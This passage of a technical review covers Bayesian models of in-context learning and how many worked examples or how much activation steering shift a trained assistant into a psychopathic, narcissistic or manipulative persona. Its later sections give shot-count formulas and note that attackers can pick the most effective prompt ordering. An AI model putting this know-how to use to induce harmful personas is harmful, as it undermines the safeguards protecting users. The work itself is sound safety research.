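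If a token is possible under P but impossible under Q, seeing it once rules out Q, whatever the prior odds. D is then infinite, so the formula is no help, and the number of tokens needed depends on how soon such a token appears. Imagine a sailor who uses "aye" for one token in 20, and a clerk who never uses it but otherwise chooses words in the same proportions. The reader can identify the sailor at the first "aye", which takes 20 tokens on average. The only evidence for the clerk is the absence of "aye", and each of his tokens adds ln(1/0.95), or 0.051 nats. If the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against the clerk, the reader needs about 224 tokens to be 99% sure it is him. The number of tokens therefore depends on which of the two is speaking, as well as on how different they are.

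Few words are impossible for a speaker, since the clerk might quote the sailor. But a single word that is 1,000 times as likely from one speaker as from the other still provides 6.9 nats of evidence, enough to cancel prior odds of 1,000 to 1.

### Many similar sources

The formula compares two sources, but a reader of real text has to consider many. If the number of sources is finite, those most similar to the true one take longest to eliminate, and the reader's doubt eventually shrinks exponentially. This doesn't hold for a continuous range of sources, because there is always another source closer to the true one.

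Suppose the coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely beforehand. Crutchfield and Marzen show that the variance of the reader's belief about that chance falls in inverse proportion to the number of tosses, so the reader needs a hundred times as much text to be ten times as precise. For a fair coin, the reader's uncertainty is about 10 percentage points after 25 tosses and 1 point after 2,500.

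The reader's excess uncertainty is how much more uncertain they are about the next token than someone who knows the bias. If the true chance of heads is p and the reader's estimate is off by a small amount e, the excess averages about e²/[2p(1 − p)] nats. After ℓ tokens, the average of e² is about p(1 − p)/ℓ. Substituting this gives an excess of about 1/(2ℓ), or 0.005 nats after 100 tosses. Riechers and colleagues derive the same law by taking a finite set of coins with evenly spaced biases and letting the number of coins grow without limit. Each doubling of the text halves the excess, but it never reaches zero.

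Sources with more unknown parameters take longer to learn. *Predictability, complexity and learning*, by Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, shows that if a source has K unknown parameters, the information that ℓ tokens provide about the future grows as (K/2) log ℓ. The excess uncertainty per token is the slope of this curve, K/(2ℓ). A character with 20 independent traits, each varying on a continuous scale, would therefore leave an excess of about 0.01 nats per token after 1,000 tokens. Natural language as a whole may take even longer to learn. Crutchfield and Marzen cite evidence that in natural text this information grows as the square root of the length, in which case halving the excess takes four times as much text. This growth includes information about everything a text gradually reveals, such as its subject and plot, as well as the speaker's identity.

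A reader can predict a text well without identifying its exact source. If the odds start at 1,000 to 1 against the correct coin, it takes about 14,400 tosses to tell a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from one that lands heads 49% of the time. Yet a reader who settled on the wrong coin would lose only 0.0008 nats per toss on average. Similarly, a model could write a convincing pirate long before the prompt contained enough evidence to identify which pirate it was.

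A little evidence can also make predictions worse. Before the first toss, the reader in the continuous example gives heads a probability of 1/2 because the range of coins is symmetrical, and this is exactly right if the coin is fair. After one head, the reader gives more weight to coins biased towards heads and raises the probability to 2/3. The reader's average loss on a fair coin, measured as minus the log of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, changes as follows.

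| Tosses seen | Average loss on a fair coin (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.752 |
| 2 | 0.765 |
| 4 | 0.759 |
| 10 | 0.732 |

The loss returns to 0.693 only in the limit. The reader is right to take a first head as evidence of bias, because most coins in its range are biased. If nearly all the coins were fair, one head would barely affect its prediction. How quickly a reader recognises a source therefore depends on the whole collection the source belongs to. By analogy, a model that has mostly read partisan authors might take a balanced author's first opinion as a sign of partisanship.

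### Transformers trained on these sources

Riechers and colleagues argue that next-token training pushes any network towards predicting text as the ideal reader would. The training loss is a sum over positions in the text. At each position, the lowest possible average loss is the ideal reader's average uncertainty about the next token. A network that reaches the lowest possible total loss must therefore match the ideal reader at every position, and its loss must fall along the text wherever earlier tokens help to predict later ones. On this account, next-token training is enough to explain in-context learning as long as the text resembles the training data.

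They tested the argument on artificial sources whose ideal curves they could calculate exactly. These included a single biased coin, the Golden Mean and Even processes, a Golden Mean variant with a five-token memory, and a mixture of two biased coins. For the simpler sources, they used two-layer transformers with internal vectors of 16 numbers, trained on sequences of 99 tokens plus a start marker. They averaged the loss at each position over 200,000 sequences.

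The test is informative because the ideal loss curve has a different shape for each source. For the single coin, the curve is flat, since past tosses don't help predict the next one. For the Golden Mean process, it drops after one token and then stays level, while for the variant it reaches its final level after five. For the Even process, it declines gradually, as in the earlier table. In each case, the transformer's loss approached the ideal curve as training went on. The paper describes the losses as nearly converging, but it shows the match as overlaid curves and doesn't give the size of the remaining gap.

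A larger, five-layer transformer learned mixtures of different numbers of coins. When tested on a fair coin, it reproduced the initial rise in loss and the later fall. With many coins in the mixture, its average excess loss approached the 1/(2ℓ) law. Without the marker at the beginning of the sequence, neither the two-layer nor the five-layer networks came close to the ideal loss at the first few positions on the coin mixtures. Other design details made little difference.

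In another experiment, the researchers mixed two kinds of text made of filler words and a name. One kind mentioned only Mr. Wonka and the other only Mr. Dursley, so the first name identified the source. The trained transformer predicted neither name with high confidence after the first "Mr.", but once a name had appeared, it predicted the same name with high confidence. A recurrent network, which reads tokens one at a time and carries a memory of fixed size, reached nearly the same loss at every position. This supports the argument that the speed of identification depends mainly on the data rather than the network's design.

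The results are for average loss, which could hide poor predictions on rare texts. A matching loss also does not show how the network keeps track of its beliefs internally. The sources are far simpler than human authors, and in most of the experiments they produce text from two possible tokens.

The theory covers only text like the training data, which is a more serious limit for personas. The training loss doesn't constrain what the network predicts after a context that could never occur in training. For such contexts, Riechers and colleagues can give only a lower limit on the loss, and they leave the actual behaviour to future work. A chat in which the assistant gives a psychopath's answers to a hundred questions in a row may well be one of these contexts. Post-training also doesn't train the model to predict a fixed collection of text, so the prior odds in a trained assistant may differ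 greatly from how often each kind of speaker appears in the pretraining data. Locking in a persona may then take many more or far fewer tokens than the formula gives for those frequencies.

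## Do transformers update on context like that ideal reader?

A prompt made of worked examples doesn't look like most documents in a model's training data. Few of those documents state that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then break off after "Marie Curie was". Yet GPT-3 gave its highest probability to "Polish" as the next word. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains this as the model inferring a hidden feature of the text, here that it lists people's nationalities. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits that paper with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning.

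### Worked examples as evidence

Xie and colleagues assume that each training document has a single hidden concept throughout, which sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model. The training data are therefore a nonergodic source. A prompt contains n examples of one concept, each k tokens long, separated by a delimiter such as a line break. If the model has learned the training distribution perfectly, it predicts by averaging over all concepts, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The prompt multiplies a wrong concept's weight, relative to the true concept's, by exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r approaches a negative number for every wrong concept, their weights all vanish as n grows, and the model's top prediction becomes the best one for the true concept.

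The joins between examples complicate this. After "German", a biography usually moves on to an occupation, not to Gandhi. Such jumps are improbable under every concept, and they can happen to favour a wrong one. The theorem therefore needs a distinguishability condition, which must hold for every wrong concept θ:

Σ KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim.

The left side is the information per token in favour of the true concept θ*, summed over the k tokens of one example. The right side is an upper bound on the misleading evidence that the start of an example and its delimiter can contribute. Longer examples can therefore meet the condition where shorter ones fail. Adding more short examples doesn't help, because each one adds another delimiter and another start.

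Xie and colleagues tested the theory on artificial text with five concepts and about 10 million tokens. Networks trained on this text became more accurate with more and longer examples in the prompt. When the training text had only one concept, extra examples made no difference. Prompts built from concepts absent from the training text also failed.

Networks that predict ordinary text about equally well can differ in how they handle prompts that don't resemble it, which limits the argument Riechers and colleagues make from training loss. On the version with a 50-word vocabulary, a 12-layer and a 16-layer transformer had the same loss on held-out text, 1.33, but answered 81% and 85% of the prompts correctly. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but answered 96% correctly.

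The theorem of Xie and colleagues applies only as the number of examples goes to infinity. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved a version for finite prompts that also allows for imperfect training. The probability of the prompt under a wrong task, divided by its probability under the right one, falls exponentially with the number of examples, and falls faster if the tasks differ more. The result holds even if the labels in the examples are random, because the inputs also reveal the task. Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. By the same reasoning, a persona prompt would pick out a character that the model already knows.

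But their conditions are too strict for the persona experiments. The central lemma requires each example to carry more than 8 log[1/(c₁c₂)] nats of information, where c₂ is a lower limit on the probability of any token in any context, and c₁, which is at most 1, reflects how independent successive examples are. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, c₂ must be below 1/128,000, so each example would have to carry more than 94 nats. A "Yes" that singles out one of five equally likely personas carries about 1.6 nats.

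### How close small transformers come

To check a network against the ideal reader, researchers need a source whose posterior they can calculate. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, call such a set-up a Bayesian wind tunnel. In one, each sequence has its own code, which pairs 20 inputs with 20 different outputs. After seeing some of the pairs, an ideal reader gives equal probability to every unused output. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters trained on only 100,000 of the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, so it couldn't have memorised them all. Its predictions differed from the exact answer by an average of 0.0008 nats. On hidden Markov models whose rules appeared at the start of the sequence, the difference was 0.0001 nats. Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to problems of this kind and do not extend it to choosing between general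 models of the data.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested a choice between families of sources. They also examined how a network behaves on text from outside its training sources, which Riechers and colleagues had left open. Their main source had a vocabulary of 64 tokens, each standing for a pair of symbols that followed separate random chains. After training, they scrambled the labels so that the two symbols were no longer independent. An ideal reader that still assumes two separate chains can never predict this text well. In one setting, its excess loss after 1,024 tokens was 2.299 bits per token, compared with 2.309 for the transformer (a bit is 0.693 nats).

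In another test, the source switched to new rules after 256 tokens. The ideal reader assumes the rules never change, so it keeps counting the outdated evidence. Feder and Urbanke calculated that its penalty for this would be 0.345 bits per token after 1,024 tokens if both chains had changed, and the transformer's penalty was 0.350. This shared mistake is stronger evidence that the transformer updates like the ideal reader than a shared success would be, since many methods might succeed on familiar text. The result also suggests that a network trained only on single-author books would be slow to register a change of speaker. Large language models may be quicker because they train on plenty of dialogue and quotation.

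Small networks can miss structure that an ideal reader would use. Feder and Urbanke gave each sequence a new, hidden assignment of labels to pairs. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer transformers had an excess loss of about 0.14 bits, slightly worse than the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian reader that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with four times as much training reached 0.040 bits, close to the ideal reader's 0.038.

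### Beliefs inside the network

Correct predictions don't reveal how a network arrives at them. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Riechers and colleagues (2024) looked for the ideal reader's belief state in a transformer's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They trained a four-layer transformer on text from a hidden Markov model with three states and three tokens. A belief assigns a probability to each state, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs for this hidden Markov model form a fractal. They used linear regression to map the 64 numbers in the final layer to the three probabilities, and the resulting points formed the same fractal. When they shuffled which belief went with which text, the regression sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

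The network did not need the whole belief state to predict the next token, because different beliefs can imply the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. It still learned to represent such beliefs differently, even though it was trained only on next-token prediction. The experiment showed that the network represents the beliefs, but did not test whether it updates them by the ideal rule.

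The source in that experiment had a single component. Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026) extended the work to a case closer to choosing a persona, in which each sequence comes from one of two versions of the same three-state model, picked at random. The ideal reader has to track which version is active and what state that version is in. Its belief covers six states, and the three probabilities for each version add up to that version's posterior probability. As evidence accumulates, one triangle of beliefs should therefore grow while the other shrinks towards a point.

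The predicted shapes appeared in the trained transformer. On new sequences, a linear map from its activations to the exact beliefs accounted for about 98.5% of the variation in those beliefs (R² of about 0.985). For an untrained network, the figure was still about 45%, presumably because even random weights preserve some information about recent tokens. Ray and colleagues add that the shapes emerge most cleanly when the network's initial weights are small, so networks with more typical initial weights may store the same beliefs less cleanly.

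### Mixtures of task vectors

The work of Yan and colleagues, whose persona measurements appeared earlier, began with small transformers too. Their sources included biased dice, random Markov chains, and linear regression problems with a new set of examples in each sequence. For each of three training tasks, such as three differently loaded dice, they averaged the hidden states after long sequences and subtracted the overall average. The result is the task vector. They then tested whether a hidden state h partway through a sequence fits the formula

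h ≈ average + Σ βₖθₖ + (a vector for the current token),

where θₖ is the vector for task k and the weights βₖ are positive and add up to one. In most layers and positions the fit was close, and the weights tracked the exact posterior probabilities of the tasks. In the last two layers of the Markov-chain network, the formula explained only 60% and 52% of the variation, because the vector for the current token came to depend on the task.

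The researchers also tested whether the network uses the mixture weights. They replaced the mixture in the hidden state with a random one and compared the network's output with the prediction that the random mixture implies. The intervention reduced the gap from 0.11 to 0.03 for the dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for the Markov chains. Moving the hidden state within the same plane but towards the wrong task vectors left a gap of 0.14 to 0.20. The weights therefore influence the predictions, and each vector stands for a particular task.

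A network that only mixed known tasks would fail on a new one. Yan and colleagues added rarer tasks to the training data, in numbers ranging up to thousands. With few of these tasks, the networks treated an unfamiliar die as a mixture of familiar dice, but with many, they estimated its probabilities from the rolls. The part of the hidden state involved in this estimate was almost at right angles to the task vectors. The next table shows the effect of suppressing either part of the hidden state. A value of 100% means that the network lost the entire benefit of its context, and a higher value means that the context made its predictions worse.

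| Source | Part suppressed | Benefit lost, familiar tasks | Benefit lost, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Task vectors | 211% | 12% |
| Dice | Separate part | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | Task vectors | 132% | 13% |
| Markov chains | Separate part | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | Task vectors | 84% | −1% |
| Regression | Separate part | 3% | 85% |

Handling an unfamiliar task in this way can still be Bayesian. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) defines both strategies as Bayesian prediction with different priors, one covering only the tasks in the training data and the other covering the whole range those tasks were drawn from. The prior affects how many tokens are needed, because an ideal reader identifies one of a few known dice much faster than it learns the probabilities of an arbitrary one. A stock character might likewise take far less text to establish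 than one with an unfamiliar combination of traits.

The formula failed on a fourth source, in which the hidden task was a string of 20 balanced brackets, scattered in order among random tokens. The network learned to predict this text almost perfectly. But at positions where a bracket depended on distant earlier ones, the task and the last three brackets together explained almost none of the variation in the hidden state. The network was storing the whole sequence of brackets so far, not a summary of it. Knowing that sequence left about 3% of the variation unexplained, while knowing only how many brackets were open left 58–84%. A network can thus predict nearly as well as the ideal reader without holding its beliefs as a mixture of task vectors. The formula held for Markov chains in which each token depended on up to ten previous ones. It is unknown whether networks represent a human character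 more like a die or more like a string of brackets.

### Why the persona test has no correct answer

Yan and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in pretrained language models, using a dozen word tasks such as translating English into French or giving an antonym. As the examples accumulated, the hidden states moved towards the vector for the right task. When the examples had an unnatural twist, the hidden states stayed nearly at right angles to all the task vectors. The pattern held in 11 of the 12 models.

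The researchers describe their persona measurements on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as qualitative evidence because they had no true posterior to compare with the measured persona weights. Calculating one would require a complete list of possible speakers, the prior probability of each, and the probability that each would write a given sentence. The researchers had set all of these themselves for the dice, but nobody has such a list for Llama's training data, and post-training changed the model without defining a new list. The label "psychopath" also doesn't assign probabilities to sentences. Researchers could ask the model to play each persona and score the statements, but a match would show only that the model is consistent with itself.

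The final weight of 0.95 on the right persona, after 128 statements, is weak evidence of Bayesian updating. The reference vectors come from the model's own hidden states after long lists, so the weight would approach one for any method that converges as the list grows. The path to that weight is more informative. The first statement raised the weight from 0.33 to 0.40, a gain of about 0.29 nats in log-odds. If every statement had added as much, the weight would have reached 0.95 after about 13 statements, but it took roughly ten times as many. An ideal reader might also slow down, since statements about the same trait repeat much of the same evidence. Alternatively, the weight may not be a probability. Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but they haven't yet tested whether changing the persona weights changes what either model writes.

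### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a test for large models that doesn't require knowing their priors. It applies to data whose order carries no information, such as tosses of a single coin. If a Bayesian reader imagines some further tosses and treats them as real, the reader's prediction should stay the same on average. This is called the martingale property.

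For example, suppose a reader starts with every bias equally likely and sees 15 heads in 50 tosses. The probability of heads on the next toss is then 16/52, or 30.8%. Imagining a head raises it to 17/53, and imagining a tail lowers it to 16/53. The average of the two, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is still 16/52. A model fails this test if its average prediction shifts after it generates tosses itself, because those tosses add no information about the coin.

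Falck and colleagues gave language models 50 coin tosses and had them generate either 25 or 100 more. With 25, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reader, though GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Violations were more common with 100. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even over a short continuation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on made-up patient records that paired a symptom with a disease. The uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with extra data than a Bayesian reader's would. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

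This matters for personas because a chatbot's replies become part of its context. If a Bayesian model gives the manipulator a probability of 17% and then continues the text on its own, its replies will eventually settle on one persona, which will be the manipulator in 17% of continuations. A model that fails the martingale test could settle on one persona more often than the evidence in the prompt warrants.

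However, the test assumes that the reader believes order is irrelevant, as it is for coin tosses. A Bayesian reader who thinks the source may change partway through will violate the martingale property, and most documents do change. Falck and colleagues also point out that a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long continuation. At 1% per step, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is 63%. They used short continuations for most of their tests for this reason, so the failures on bell-curve data are stronger evidence than those over 100 tosses.

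### Forgetting old evidence

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when the source does change. The researchers gave language models 50 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, followed by 50 from one that lands heads 25% of the time. A reader who weighs all 100 tosses equally would end with an estimate near 50%, but the models' estimates moved much closer to 25%. To describe this, the researchers multiplied the weight of all earlier evidence by a factor γ at each new toss. A γ of 1 gives the standard Bayesian update, and lower values mean faster forgetting.

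The sum of the weights cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is the model's effective memory in tosses. The table shows the effective memory of the three models that Gupta and colleagues tested both before and after post-training.

| Model | γ before | Memory (tosses) | γ after | Memory (tosses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |

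Gupta and colleagues say that the models broadly follow Bayesian updating and that most of their errors come from poor priors. All the models started with a bias towards heads, but several values of γ are too low for forgetting to be a small correction to Bayesian updating. In the post-trained Llama, a toss from five steps back has only about 2% of the weight of the latest one. Some forgetting is reasonable for a reader who expects the coin to change, but forgetting this fast suits a coin that changes about every two tosses, which few coins do. The researchers also suggest that post-training generally makes models forget faster, but only two of these three pairs support this, and Mistral shows the opposite.

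Forgetting rates measured on coin tosses probably don't apply to personas. If persona evidence faded as quickly, a memory of 1.9 answers worth 1.6 nats each could raise the log-odds by only about 3 nats, too little for the model to adopt a persona with prior odds of 99 to 1 against it. But Bigelow and colleagues found that the same post-trained Llama kept changing its answers over dozens of shots.

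### What the violations cost

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models fail the martingale test and ask how much worse this makes the models' predictions. For data whose order doesn't matter, they split a model's excess loss into the loss that remains after averaging its predictions over different orderings of the examples, and the extra loss from using a single ordering.

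The total was small in simple cases. After 256 tosses of a coin, the predictions of Qwen2.5-7B differed from a Bayesian reader's by 0.020 bits, and those of the 14-billion-parameter version by 0.011. For a source with four symbols, the differences were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. (The researchers first mixed in 1% of a uniform distribution to rule out extreme errors.)

With that much data, a method that copies the observed frequencies does almost as well, so these figures alone can't show that the model is Bayesian. The two methods differ more after only a few examples, when copying frequencies gives zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet. After four examples from the four-symbol source, the order-averaged predictions of the 7-billion-parameter model were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian answer than to the observed frequencies. But they were about as close to a rule that adds one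 to every count as to the Bayesian answer. That rule is itself Bayesian, with a slightly different prior, so the test can't show which prior the model has.

Chlon and colleagues traced much of the order effect to how transformers encode each token's position. When they restarted the position numbers at each example, the variation between orderings fell by a factor of about 21, although the average loss rose slightly. Small transformers trained without any position information showed no order effect.

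The order of the evidence hurt predictions more on a more realistic task, in which models answered factual questions from 3 to 60 pieces of evidence. Averaging over orderings improved the predictions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 0.104 nats per token and those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 0.010. A reader would need about 0.092 nats of evidence per token to identify Kelsey Piper from 200 tokens. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but in some models the order of a prompt could matter about as much as the evidence it contains about the speaker.

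The models on both sides of this dispute are old. The newest model Falck and colleagues tested was GPT-4, and the other studies used open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Current models may behave differently.

### Three senses of "Bayesian"

A model is Bayesian in the strictest sense if it stores a posterior and updates it by Bayes' rule on every prompt. Small transformers trained on simple, known sources come close to this, and in Yan and colleagues' experiments the stored weights also control the output. The large models that Falck and colleagues tested do not meet this standard, at least for data whose order doesn't matter.

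Chlon and colleagues defend a weaker claim, that a model's predictions are close to a Bayesian reader's on average. This could support an estimate of how many tokens a typical prompt needs to bring in a persona, but it offers little protection against someone who searches for an unusual prompt. When Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orderings of the same four examples, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points. An average over the orderings hides this range, and an attacker can use the most effective ordering.

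"Bayesian" can also mean just that a formula with a prior and accumulating evidence fits the model's behaviour. Such a formula can be useful even if nothing inside the model corresponds to its parts, but its parameters are then hard to interpret. Suppose a model becomes more likely than not to answer as a new persona after 20 shots. A log prior of −10 with 0.5 nats of evidence per shot fits this, and so does a log prior of −5 with 0.25 nats per shot. For an exact Bayesian reader, we could tell the two apart because the probability of the new persona would rise more steeply in the first case. But a model with the first prior that weighs the evidence correctly and answers somewhat at random could also produce the shallower curve, so the fit may predict the number of shots well and still give the wrong prior.

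## How many examples shift a trained assistant to another persona?

Bigelow and colleagues provide the most detailed curves for a trained assistant in their questionnaire experiment. They varied the number of examples in small steps and fitted a formula for the point at which a new persona takes over. They also altered the model's internal activations to change its behaviour, and the same formula covers both methods.

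### Five personas and up to 128 shots

Three of the five personas make up what psychologists call the dark triad: psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). The other two are a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. Each persona has 1,000 statements and would answer "Yes" to half and "No" to the rest, so a model can't match the persona by agreeing with everything.

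Bigelow and colleagues tested 25 prompt lengths from 0 to 128 shots. At each length they drew 100 random sequences of shots, added a random new statement to each, and recorded the probability the model gave the persona's answer. They checked the results from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Every answer in a prompt agreed with the persona, so the counts apply to one-sided prompts.

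For all five personas, Llama's averages followed an S-shaped curve that crossed one half and levelled off before 128 shots, or about 4,000 tokens. The researchers plot the transition points but don't list their values, so 128 shots is an upper bound.

### From Bayes' rule to a formula

The formula compares two hypotheses. One is the target persona, c, and the other is its complement, c′, which covers every other way of answering. For a prompt x, Bayes' rule gives

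log-odds of c = log[p(c)/p(c′)] + log[p(x|c)/p(x|c′)].

The first term, the log prior odds, doesn't depend on the prompt, so the researchers replace it with a constant, b. This constant is negative for a persona that the model rarely adopts unprompted.

The other term is the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues assume that each answer that conflicts with a hypothesis lowers that hypothesis's log-likelihood by a fixed amount. They count every answer in the prompt, all of which fit c, as conflicting with c′. The evidence after N shots would then be proportional to N, as it is for an ideal reader comparing two fixed sources.

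Real models respond more gradually. Earlier work on long prompts, including jailbreaks with hundreds of examples, found that a model's error on the nth example falls roughly as a power of n. Bigelow and colleagues borrow this pattern to discount the evidence. In effect, the nth shot contributes A·n^(−α), where A is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. Adding up the contributions of N shots, with an integral in place of the sum, gives

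[A/(1 − α)]·N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α),

where γ stands for A/(1 − α). With α = 0, every shot would count equally. The larger α is, the faster the contribution of each new shot shrinks.

The last technique is activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's hidden state while it processes the prompt. To build the vector, the researchers recorded the hidden state after each statement followed by the persona's answer, and again after the same statement followed by the opposite answer. The vector, d, is the average difference between the two. They then added m·d to the hidden state at one layer, where m is the steering strength. A positive m pushes the model towards the persona, and a negative m pushes it away.

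Suppose that the log-odds of the persona are a linear function of the hidden state v, so that they equal w·v plus a constant. Replacing v with v + m·d then changes them by m(w·d), whatever the prompt says. Writing a for w·d gives the full formula:

log-odds of c = am + b + γN^(1−α).

At the transition point the log-odds are zero, so γN^(1−α) = −(am + b), and therefore

N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

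If am + b is already positive, the persona leads with no shots at all.

As an invented example, let γ = 1 and α = 0.4, with no steering. If b = −6, N* is 6^(1/0.6), or about 20 shots, which is roughly 600 tokens at 31 tokens per shot. If b = −12, N* is about 63 shots, or roughly 2,000 tokens. The last column of the table adds steering worth 4 nats to the b = −6 case.

| Shots | Probability of persona, b = −6 | Probability, b = −12 | Probability, b = −6 with steering (am = 4) |
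|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | <0.01% | 12% |
| 5 | 3% | <0.01% | 65% |
| 10 | 12% | 0.03% | 88% |
| 20 | 51% | 0.3% | 98% |
| 40 | 96% | 5% | 99.9% |
| 80 | 99.96% | 87% | >99.99% |

Doubling the starting deficit from 6 to 12 nats more than triples the number of shots needed. An ideal reader, who gains one nat from every shot, would need 6 and 12 shots. In the formula, the first shot adds 1 nat, the twentieth about 0.18 and the hundredth about 0.10, so the last part of a large deficit takes many shots to make up. Anything that lowers a persona's prior odds therefore delays the transition more than it would for the ideal reader.

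The effect of steering depends on how close the model is to its transition point. The same steering raises the probability by 12 percentage points with no examples and by 76 points with ten, but makes almost no difference with eighty. Bigelow and colleagues consider this relevant to safety because a small change in the prompt or the activations can suddenly change the model's behaviour near the transition point.

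### How well the formula fits

For each persona and model, the researchers fitted the four parameters (a, b, γ and α) to 725 averages, one for each combination of 25 shot counts and 29 steering strengths. They held out about three neighbouring strengths at a time, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the held-out values. The table gives the correlations between predictions and results.

| Model | Correlation, persona's answers | Correlation, transition points |
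|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | – |

Steering changed the model's answers even when the prompt contained no examples, and when there were examples, it shifted the whole curve left or right. This is good evidence that the effects of examples and steering add up on the log-odds scale. If steering only made the model more sensitive to the examples, it would have no effect on an empty prompt.

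The test is less informative about forecasting, because the researchers held out steering strengths but kept every number of shots in the fitting data. A developer would more likely want to measure a model's behaviour over the first ten shots and predict whether it will change persona at thirty or at three hundred, which is harder. The correlations are also inflated because many of the averages lie on the flat parts of the curve, near 0 or 1, where any S-shaped curve with roughly the right midpoint would fit. A correlation would stay high even if every predicted transition point were twice the true one, although the plots show the predicted boundary close to the observed one.

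The fit was weaker (a correlation of 0.87) for traits that the assistant already has or readily adopts, such as an interest in science. This may be partly because these curves start high and have less room to rise.

### Is steering a change in the prior?

Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as changing the model's prior and examples as providing evidence. In the formula, a change in the prior is equivalent to a single piece of evidence with a fixed strength, because both add a constant to the log-odds. "Prior" is still a reasonable name for the constant that steering adds, since it doesn't depend on what the prompt contains.

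Steering worked well in only one layer or a few. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best was layer 12 of 32. Yan and colleagues examined the same layer in their question-and-answer experiment, where they presented 12 new statements after psychopathic answers. As the number of answers grew, the layer's hidden states for all 12 statements converged on the same point. By the last layer, the hidden states had split into two groups, because the psychopath would deny some of the statements. This suggests that the middle of the network represents the persona and later layers determine the answer, which would explain why steering at layer 12 can change both "Yes" and "No" answers.

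Log-odds changed linearly with steering strength only between −3 and 3 for the dark triad, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic personas. With much stronger steering, the probability of the persona's answer drifted back to one half, even after a long prompt of consistent answers. The model was then answering more or less at random, so a probability of one half no longer marked a transition between personas.

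The steering vectors also changed with the context. When the researchers rebuilt a vector with one example in the prompt, it pointed in a noticeably different direction from the original. Vectors built with several examples had a weaker effect than the original at the same length, which the researchers describe as counter-intuitive. Both results fit poorly with a theory in which each persona has one fixed direction.

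A model's beliefs may follow curves instead. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.2 continue lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve, so the model had to infer the mean and spread. Its internal representations of both lay on curved surfaces. If representations of personas are also curved, a short push along a straight line would stay near the surface and a long one would leave it, which would fit the breakdown at high strengths. Nobody seems to have tested this for personas.

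Steering had no clear effect in some models, including Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such a model might represent beliefs non-linearly, that their method of building the steering vector might be flawed, or that the model might have no distinct representation of the trait. For these models, the formula's account of steering has no support, though its account of how examples affect the model could still be right.

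### What the starting value measures

As the previous section noted, different combinations of prior and evidence can give the same transition point. The formula appears to solve this problem. With no shots and no steering, the log-odds equal b, so the model's answers to an empty prompt reveal the prior.

But this works only if the ordinary assistant never gives the persona's answer. Suppose it gives the psychopath's answer to 20% of the statements, because a harmless character could also agree with "I have what it takes to get to the top". Then even a model whose prior for the psychopath was one in a million would give the psychopath's answer about 20% of the time before it saw any examples, and the formula would give b = −1.39.

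A variant of the formula allows for this. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, write the probability of a correct answer as

p₀ + (q − p₀)·σ(b + γN^(1−α)),

where σ converts log-odds into a probability, p₀ is the probability before the transition and q is the level the curve reaches afterwards. N* is then the midpoint between p₀ and q, which need not be one half. This version is more realistic, but the answers to an empty prompt now reveal p₀ instead of the prior, and b has to come from the shape of the rest of the curve. The original formula is therefore safer as a way to predict behaviour than as a measurement of how improbable a model considers a persona.

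### Why the evidence builds up slowly

The power law in the formula describes how the growth of evidence slows but doesn't explain why. One likely cause is that statements about the same trait overlap, which would slow an ideal reader too. Kowalyshyn and colleagues likewise interpret α as a sign of diminishing returns from correlated observations. The slow growth departs from the ideal only if the ideal reader treats every answer as independent, as the linear version of the formula does.

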